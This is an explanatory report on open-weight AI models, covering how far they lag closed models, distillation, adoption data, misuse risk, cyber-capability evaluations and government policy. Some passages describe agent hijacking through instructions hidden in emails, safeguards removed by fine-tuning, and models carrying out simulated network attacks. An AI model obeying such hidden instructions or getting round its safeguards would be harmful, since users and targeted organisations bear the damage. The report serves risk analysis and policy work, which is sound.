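Hugging Face's autumn survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), estimates that open-weight models trail API-only models by two to five months on a leaderboard that combines several tests, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. For cybersecurity, it estimates a lag of six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

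| Estimate | Test | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |
| Reynolds | Composite leaderboard | Autumn 2026 | 2–5 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Cybersecurity version of the same index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The first three roughly agree, but Epoch AI's four months depends on a generous rule. Its index combines many benchmarks into one uncertain score. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. To allow for this uncertainty, the analysis recalculates all the scores many times from random samples of the results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can count as equal. If the open-weight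 model's score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months.

The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months (8/14 × 12). This is only a rough check, but it fits the stricter rule better.

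The choice of method also affects estimates of how the lag has changed. In 2024, a team at Epoch that included Cottier put the lag at about a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its index to estimate an average lag of three months since January 2023. The two estimates cover much of the same period, so most of the apparent improvement must come from the change of method. The later rise from three months to four is a better comparison, and suggests that open-weight models fell slightly further behind in early 2026.

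The cybersecurity estimate measures a narrower skill. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

GLM-5.3 had also been out for at least a month by then, so part of its lag had built up since its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models by release date and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So open-weight models seem to be catching up in cybersecurity, though they are further behind there than on general tests.

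### Is the real gap wider?

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar questions, without improving it much at anything else. If developers of open-weight models do this more than their closed competitors, public benchmarks will understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

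Tuning to the public tests is a plausible explanation, and Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimate. But the private benchmarks may also test different skills, and about 110 results across 17 benchmarks is a small sample. The comparison suggests that the usual estimates are too short, but it is weaker evidence of how much to add to them.

Lag estimates can also miss closed models that the public can't use. If a company tests a model internally for three months before selling access, a lag counted from the public release is three months shorter than the true one. Companies also keep some models from most customers for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results.

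Epoch AI's estimate could also err in the other direction and overstate the gap. Its data includes open-weight models tested through the hosts Fireworks and Together, and some hosts run models badly, which can lower the models' scores.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies a lot by task. On questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch also tried to automate its own work by giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that no model was good enough to replace the staff. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

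On some tasks the gap has disappeared. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 went straight to first place in a contest where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it. According to 凤凰网, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 at designing a web page from a single prompt, and its output tokens cost less than a tenth as much.

Long tasks show what a lag of a few months means in practice. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla used METR's data to calculate a lag of 4.4 months. For closed models, this task length doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks that are

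2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours. An open-weight model 4.4 months behind would manage about 7. Someone with a ten-hour task would have to pay for the closed model or wait.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks many people still pay for the best models because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, leaving open models in "a state of perpetual catch-up". Closed models can therefore earn much more revenue than open ones even when the lag is short.

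### How capabilities travel

Some knowledge spreads because developers publish their methods, which competitors can then use in their next models. For example, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 uses a modified version of DeepSeek's sparse attention, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Sparse attention draws on only some of the earlier tokens, which saves a lot of computation on long texts. Zhipu used it to make longer prompts practical.

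Competitors can also learn what is worth trying from a product whose details are secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without their weights, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Interconnects attributes R1's short lag to DeepSeek's quick switch to reasoning models. It attributes Kimi K3's short lag to Moonshot's skill at scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments.

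Later developers also need less computing to reach a given level than the first developer did. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴, a fifth as many. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out less than three years after GPT-4 and scored 146, while the first version of GPT-4 scored 126. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly an eleventh of the computing, though the computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. These numbers don't show how much of the reduction came from better methods, better data or copying.

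Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, including knowledge of failed experiments that papers usually leave out. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA at Meta, and Mistral published its first model only a few months after they left. SemiAnalysis calls the departures from Meta's research lab "the Mistral exodus".

### Distillation from API outputs

A developer can also train its own model on a closed model's replies, as the Stanford researchers did to make Alpaca. Those replies can include working code, solved problems and good explanations, all of which are expensive to get from people.

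Closed developers have complained about this repeatedly. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on output from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, around 300 times as many examples as Alpaca used.

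How much distillation helped is disputed, and outsiders can't easily find out. A provider may be able to tell from its logs that an account collected a suspicious number of replies, but not what the account's owner did with them or how good the resulting model would have been without them. The accusers also have a commercial interest in attributing their competitors' progress to copying.

Some distillation happens by accident. When Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not deliberately added OpenAI's output to their pretraining data. But the web pages they had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A provider can't prevent this by banning customers who break its terms, because it can't stop people from posting a chatbot's answers online.

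Providers can make deliberate distillation harder by showing customers less of what a model generates. For instance, when OpenAI encrypts a model's reasoning, a customer can train on the answer but not on the steps that led to it.

Even if a provider blocked distillation completely, it would only slow the spread of capabilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave only selected partners access, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By September, Anthropic's researchers had found similar capabilities in GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano,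 Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as five months.

GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, not quite matching Mythos Preview's 165. But Mythos Preview would have been hard to distil, because most people had no access to it. Keeping it private probably gave Anthropic's partners a few months to fix their software, but did not stop another company from building something similar.

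### How to measure use

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | How much anyone uses a copy after saving it |
| Derivative models | Published models that name another model as their base | Versions that companies keep to themselves |
| Routed traffic | Tokens that pass through a service such as OpenRouter | Use on private machines and under direct contracts with hosts |

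Downloads are the easiest to count, but automated tests can fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and use it for a year. Hugging Face's counts also leave out the many people in China who use ModelScope instead.

Hugging Face has more than 3 million public models, most of which are rarely downloaded. According to its summer report, as 华尔街见闻 describes it, 85.6% of the repositories have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, while 1.5% draw 99.2% of the downloads. That 1.5% came to about 44,000 repositories at the end of July.

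Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. theCUBE Research notes that these figures cover only repositories that declare a parameter count. They also include many models that don't generate text, such as small ones that sort messages or help a search engine find similar documents.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a better picture of language models, covering about 1,500 of the main ones and leaving out image generators and models used for search. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters still made up about 75% of downloads, but the most popular group had between 7 and 9 billion, with a third of the total. A model of that size can handle simple chat and coding and run on a home computer.

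### The Chinese lead

By March 2026, the models that Lambert and Brand tracked had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion, or 56%, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models had overtaken American ones only the previous summer. Most of their lead came from Alibaba's Qwen, which had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Llama.

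China's share is smaller in a broader count by Longpre and colleagues, which covers 851,000 models of all kinds. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports the study's shares as 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. Both counts assign a model to the country of the account or company that released it, so neither shows where the model's users live.

Developers quickly changed which models they built on. Only 1% of the new derivative models that Lambert and Brand counted in January 2024 were based on Qwen, compared with 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The share based on European models, mainly Mistral's, fell from 58% to 4%.

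Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's by the end of July 2026, according to Constellation Research. Developers were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and there were over 170,000 by late November. Many derivatives contain little new work. The third-largest source was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Lambert and Brand exclude most repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads, so their shares are probably a better guide to which models people build on.

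OpenRouter's traffic shows the same shift between countries. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% over the fourteen months to January 2026. Mozilla found that by August, seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's overall top ten were Chinese. DeepSeek had also taken first place by number of requests, which Google had held for 51 weeks.

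The measures differ much more for individual developers than for countries. Qwen is far ahead in downloads and derivatives, but DeepSeek led on OpenRouter, with 31.1% of open-model tokens in January 2026. Meta's share on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% to zero within seven months, while people kept downloading Llama. The OpenRouter data covers only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means only that no Meta model was among them. Lambert and Brand's claim that all the usage data follows a similar distribution is therefore true for countries but too strong for companies.

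Lambert and Brand also propose a fairer way to compare downloads of models of different ages and sizes:

RAM = D / C

A model's "relative adoption metric" is its number of downloads a certain number of days after release, divided by the number that the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 751,000 downloads after 14 days, compared with 84,000 for the tenth most popular model, so its metric was 8.9.

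Some American models do very well by this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was at 20.3 after 180 days, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre GPU, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needs several. The metric compares models within broad size groups, but it still partly reflects how easily people can run a model as well as how much they like it.

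### Who runs the largest models?

Downloads can be a poor measure of how much a large model is used. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and within about a month it accounted for 27.2% of the open-model tokens in OpenRouter's data, but Lambert and Brand found no matching rise in downloads. With 309 billion parameters, the model was too big for most people's computers, but a hosting company could download it once and serve thousands of customers.

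In May 2026, the ten most downloaded language models with more than 250 billion parameters had about 119 million downloads combined, while Qwen3-VL-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, had 207 million.

Even the smaller number greatly overstates how many people run these models. DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million downloads, and running a separate copy for each one on an eight-GPU server would take nearly 200 million GPUs. Most of the downloads must have been automated requests, repeated copying within the same company, or files that nobody ever ran.

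Some large companies run such models on their own hardware, and neither downloads nor OpenRouter's traffic would show how much. But a suitable server is expensive and needs to be kept busy, so most users of the largest models probably reach them through a host's API. Public weights mainly give these users a wider choice of suppliers.

Many people can run small models at home. These take longer than large open models to catch up with the best closed models, but the extra delay is smaller than their size might suggest. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

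## What risks does releasing weights add, and what have governments done about it?

When people misuse an API-only model, its provider can close their accounts, tighten its filters or withdraw the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines, and can't see how people use those copies. The danger depends on what the model can do and what people could already do without it.

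### What a developer gives up

Deleting a dangerous model from a website doesn't remove the copies people have saved, but it would put off many casual users, according to Bengio and colleagues. The developer of an open-weight model also can't fix a flaw for everyone at once, as the provider of a closed model can. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Until they do, products that companies built on the old version keep the flaw.

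Anyone with the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards by training the model further. If somebody does this and causes harm, it is unclear who should be held accountable.

The largest models are so big that most people probably use them through hosting companies, which can watch for misuse and ban customers. This restores a little control, but a criminal group with some money can rent its own server, and small models don't need a host.

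Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee control either, since somebody may steal them or, as happened with LLaMA, leak them. But as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights.

### How to work out what a release adds

A model that gives harmful advice may add nothing to what a search engine already offers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology. Their framework has six steps:

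1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Consider how well existing defences deal with that risk.
4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that earlier studies of misuse often left out some of these steps, so the studies couldn't show how much risk open models added.

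A government test from July 2026 makes it possible to apply the framework to one threat. The threat is a criminal who has got into a small company's network and wants a model to carry out the rest of the attack (step 1). Criminals attack such networks without AI, and they could already download GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking until then (step 2). Companies defend themselves with software updates and monitoring, though small ones often do this badly (step 3).

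*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides evidence on step 4. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published it four days before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. In one test, the model attacked a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

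On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if somebody told it to and gave it initial access.

So Kimi K3 let people do more than they could with GLM-5.2. Comparing it with the stronger closed American models understates what it added, because the testers switched off those models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal therefore has to choose between Kimi K3 and a stronger model that may refuse to help and whose provider can close the account.

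Companies can defend themselves by fixing known flaws, improving their monitoring, and using the same models to look for weaknesses (step 5). The main uncertainty is how closely the simulation resembles a real company (step 6). The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open. One success in ten attempts is also a rough measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

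On this evidence, releasing Kimi K3 probably increased the risk to badly defended networks by a moderate amount and changed little for well-defended ones.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought that open models added little to the risk of cyberattacks. They worried more about sexual images of people who had not consented, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and victims had few defences. Their view of cyberattacks was reasonable for the models of the time, but it doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, in which Anthropic found hacking skills similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview.

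### Can small increases add up to a large one?

Even if every developer measures marginal risk honestly, the total risk can become large. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release may look acceptable on its own while the increases accumulate. To use invented numbers, suppose each new model makes some kind of attack 5% more likely than the one before. After ten releases, the attack is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

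times as likely, and after thirty it is 4.3 times as likely, although no single developer added more than 5%.

This happens because the baseline keeps rising. GLM-5.2 was part of the baseline for Kimi K3, which then became part of the baseline for every later model. Two developers with similar unreleased models can each cite the other's plans to justify their own.

One remedy is to compare each new model with what people could do at some fixed date, as well as with the latest alternatives. If an equally capable model is already available for download, one developer can't protect many people by holding back, so it is sensible for that developer to decide based on marginal risk. A government that can make rules for many developers also needs the fixed-date comparison, because it has to consider the total risk.

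### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed that a skilled and well-equipped group would try to adapt the model for harmful purposes, so they tried this themselves first.

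The team trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. The biology version could search the web, and the cybersecurity version practised on problems from hacking contests. The team compared both with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with other companies' open-weight models.

The retrained gpt-oss did worse in both areas than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety policy. Compared with the other open-weight models, gpt-oss seemed to add slightly to what people could do in biology but did not advance capabilities substantially. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

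This is a much better test than asking the published model dangerous questions and counting refusals, because it accounts for other people changing the model. OpenAI also checked both the absolute and the marginal risk. But OpenAI set the limit and did the testing itself, and it wanted to release the model. Someone with a better training method could also make gpt-oss more capable in a few years, and OpenAI could not withdraw it.

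Not every developer publishes such tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities or safeguards.

### Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out?

Because people can remove the safeguards that developers add after training, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous things during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed text about biological threats from the training data. A program picked out documents that contained suspicious terms, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

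The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the team found no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. Bengio and colleagues also cite the tenfold advantage, but caution that filtering may harm useful capabilities.

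That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training text, so a well-funded group could use far more. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering protects less well when a model can search the web. Filtering would probably be harder to apply to cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and a lot of it is ordinary programming. It has to happen before training, so it can't help with models people have already downloaded.

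### How well do the safeguards of current models work?

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Its refusals seem to have depended on whether a request was obviously malicious rather than on whether the work was dangerous.

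GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, although it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI checked how detailed the answers were but not whether they were correct, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help someone do harm. However, CAISI tested the model with its safeguards in place, so a determined person could get at least this much out of it.

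Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in something like an email so that a model working through someone's inbox obeys the attacker. None of the 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2, but it resisted attacks designed specifically for it less well than American closed models did.

AISI reported that its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". An attempt at the simulated network that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could afford many failed attempts at that price.

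The open-weight models were still much less capable than the best closed ones. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20. The gap of a few months in cybersecurity therefore still matters, and AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare.

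### Do open weights help defenders?

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and other technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that many independent researchers will find and fix more flaws than one company can. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

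The letter contains no measurements to support these claims, but there is good evidence for part of the argument. CAISI could run a wide range of tests on GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Zhipu had published the weights. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, Moonshot's hosting limited them to a few cyber tests. Their overall estimate of the model's cyber ability rested on a single benchmark. Open weights also let outsiders trace emergent misalignment to particular activations, and AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights.

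It is less clear that outsiders can fix the flaws they find. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) examines the comparison with open-source software, where a programmer can often trace a bug to its cause, write a correction and submit it to the project. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model usually can't see the training data that caused it, so if a model overuses the word "delve", outsiders can only guess which texts caused this. They can fine-tune their own copy, but only the original developer can correct the problem at its source. Nobel and colleagues still think that wide testing helps developers design better safeguards.

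In a statement for Anthropic a few days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that wide access favours defenders, saying it was at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. His main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Defenders are better placed in software because a company can release a fix within days, though many users install it late.

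Defenders also don't always need weights. Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software without giving them the weights. A hospital that can't send its data to another company is better off running its own model, though that model will usually be weaker. Being able to run a model without monitoring is useful to both defenders and attackers, and probably more useful to attackers. There is strong evidence that open weights help safety research, but the claim that they help defenders more than attackers is still a guess.

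### Release, limits and delay

The letter had 25 signatories when it came out, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. The list later grew to more than 200, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. Many of them also have commercial reasons to favour open models, because they sell chips, hosting or cloud services.

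Amodei agrees with much of this. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes with them. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

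An article in Just Security similarly argues for standards that any model would have to meet, wherever it came from. These would cover resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and to hijacking, among other things.

Anthropic sells closed models, so limits on open ones could help it commercially. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warned of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies benefit from rules that keep out competitors. Applying the same threshold to open and closed models partly answers this concern. But people can change a model once its weights are published, so a fair test has to be harder for an open-weight model to pass than for a closed one.

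Other people would accept releasing the weights later. Developers can stage a release by giving a model to progressively larger groups, as OpenAI did with different sizes of GPT-2, and look for problems before everyone has it. Approved researchers could meanwhile study the model through controlled access. EleutherAI similarly was willing to copy GPT-3 but not to publish a model of unprecedented size. A delay helps only if defenders use the time, and any competitor can cut it short by publishing a similar model first.

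People disagree mainly about what to do when nobody knows whether a very capable model is dangerous. If governments wait for demonstrated harm, they will act too late to recall the model that caused it. But predictions of harm have also been wrong. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and nine months later it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The argument for testing before release is therefore strongest for capabilities that could cause very serious harm the first time someone misused them.

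### American policy from 2024 to 2026

The US government studied the question in 2024, after President Biden ordered a report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, evaluate it regularly and be ready to act.

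The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, welcomed the report and noted that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also said open-weight models could "drive innovation, reduce costs, increase consumer choice".

The Trump administration went further in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. One reason, a strategic one, was that American open models could become global standards if businesses and researchers around the world built on them.

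A year later, American companies were building on Chinese models instead, and Kimi K3 made officials more worried about this. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios reporting, says officials considered restrictions on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and other regulatory pressure. In 2025, the Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would have effectively blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence.

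On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should have to meet the same standards as American ones. But Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, warned that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

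The administration had also been working on a way to test models before release. In June, President Trump signed an order that allowed the government to access certain models in the 30 days before they came out. On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies a framework for these tests. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework left out American open-weight models.

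The White House didn't plan to publish the framework, so the details come from unnamed people. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, the tests would be voluntary and cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. The government might review open-weight models later if their capabilities improved sharply.

The exemption is understandable, since the best American open-weight models were well behind the closed ones and it spared small developers some work. But testing a model before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. If an American company published an open-weight model with unexpectedly strong hacking skills, the government might discover this only after thousands of people had downloaded it.

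By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for allegedly distilling American models, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes the American response as a mix of procurement limits, technical measures against distillation and support for American open models. CAISI still tests Chinese models and publishes the results, which can influence buyers. But the standards institute it belongs to can issue only voluntary guidelines, according to Just Security.

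### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has lighter rules for some open models but doesn't exempt the most powerful ones. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models can be summarised like this:

| Model | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Closed, or with a restrictive licence | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
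| Free and open-source licence, with public weights and information about the architecture and use | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| "Systemic risk", open or closed | All the duties in the first row, and also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack |

The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission can also classify a model this way because of its capabilities or reach.

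The exemption also depends on the licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires a separate agreement for users above a certain size. Llama's limit of 700 million users would therefore probably rule it out, and the revenue limits for Kimi K3 and Ergo may do the same. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such conditions.

The threshold tracks capability less well over time, because developers need less and less computing to train equally capable models. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice the limit to train, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a clearly more capable model, took less than half the limit. Unless the Commission steps in, a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 can avoid duties that would apply to GPT-4.

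Some of the duties for systemic-risk models are also hard to apply to open weights. A developer can test a model and reduce its risks before publishing it, but will struggle to report incidents on machines it can't monitor. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but this won't remove copies people have already saved.

### China's draft export controls

China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and companies exporting other open-source technology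 would get a simpler licensing procedure. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

The draft therefore wouldn't affect models like Kimi K3, which people had been downloading since July. But a new model's weights aren't public yet, so if its technology is on the list, the developer may need the government's permission to release them, even if that permission is easy to get. This would let Chinese officials hold back the weights of a particularly capable model while its developer kept selling foreigners access through an API.

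Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the proposal.

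## Can researchers be given deeper access without a public release?

A company can let outsiders study a model more closely than its ordinary API allows while keeping the weights on its own servers. A free service already gives researchers this kind of access to open-weight models. Developers of closed models have mostly limited it to a few chosen evaluators and have seldom let them see the model's activations.

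### Shevlane's proposal

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers give people controlled use of a model instead of a copy. A model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. Shevlane compared access to the tool with a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

Giving researchers deeper access without a public release takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could turn away users who plan to do that, rather than remove medicine from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around these limits by retraining the model or building their own version.

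Shevlane thought that publishing a model with something missing was a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, by leaving out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online could use the whole model, while the others couldn't produce any text.

The GPT-3 API was one of Shevlane's early examples of structured access, but structured access can be deeper than that API allowed. Shevlane suggested that academics could run interpretability tests on a private model without receiving a copy of it. Critics thought structured access would give AI companies too much power. Shevlane replied that governments could regulate access or that companies could let someone else decide who gets it.

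### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to work out what such a service should offer. They divided access into five categories:

- **Sampling:** sending prompts automatically, seeing logits and choosing how the program picks each token.
- **Fine-tuning:** training on examples, with a custom loss function or by reinforcement learning.
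- **Inspecting:** reading weights, activations and gradients.
- **Modifying:** changing weights or activations while the model runs.
- **Meta:** getting training data, copies saved during training, families of related models, and information about the architecture and training.

They then reviewed 66 papers on AI safety. They started with work published since 2020 by five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited it.

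| Research area | Papers | API | Openly available model | Model built in-house | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone, while a third of the evaluation papers did. The sample began with papers from AI labs, so it overstates how many researchers can study a model built in-house. Only one of the 18 purely academic papers studied such a model. The review also couldn't include projects that people gave up for lack of access.

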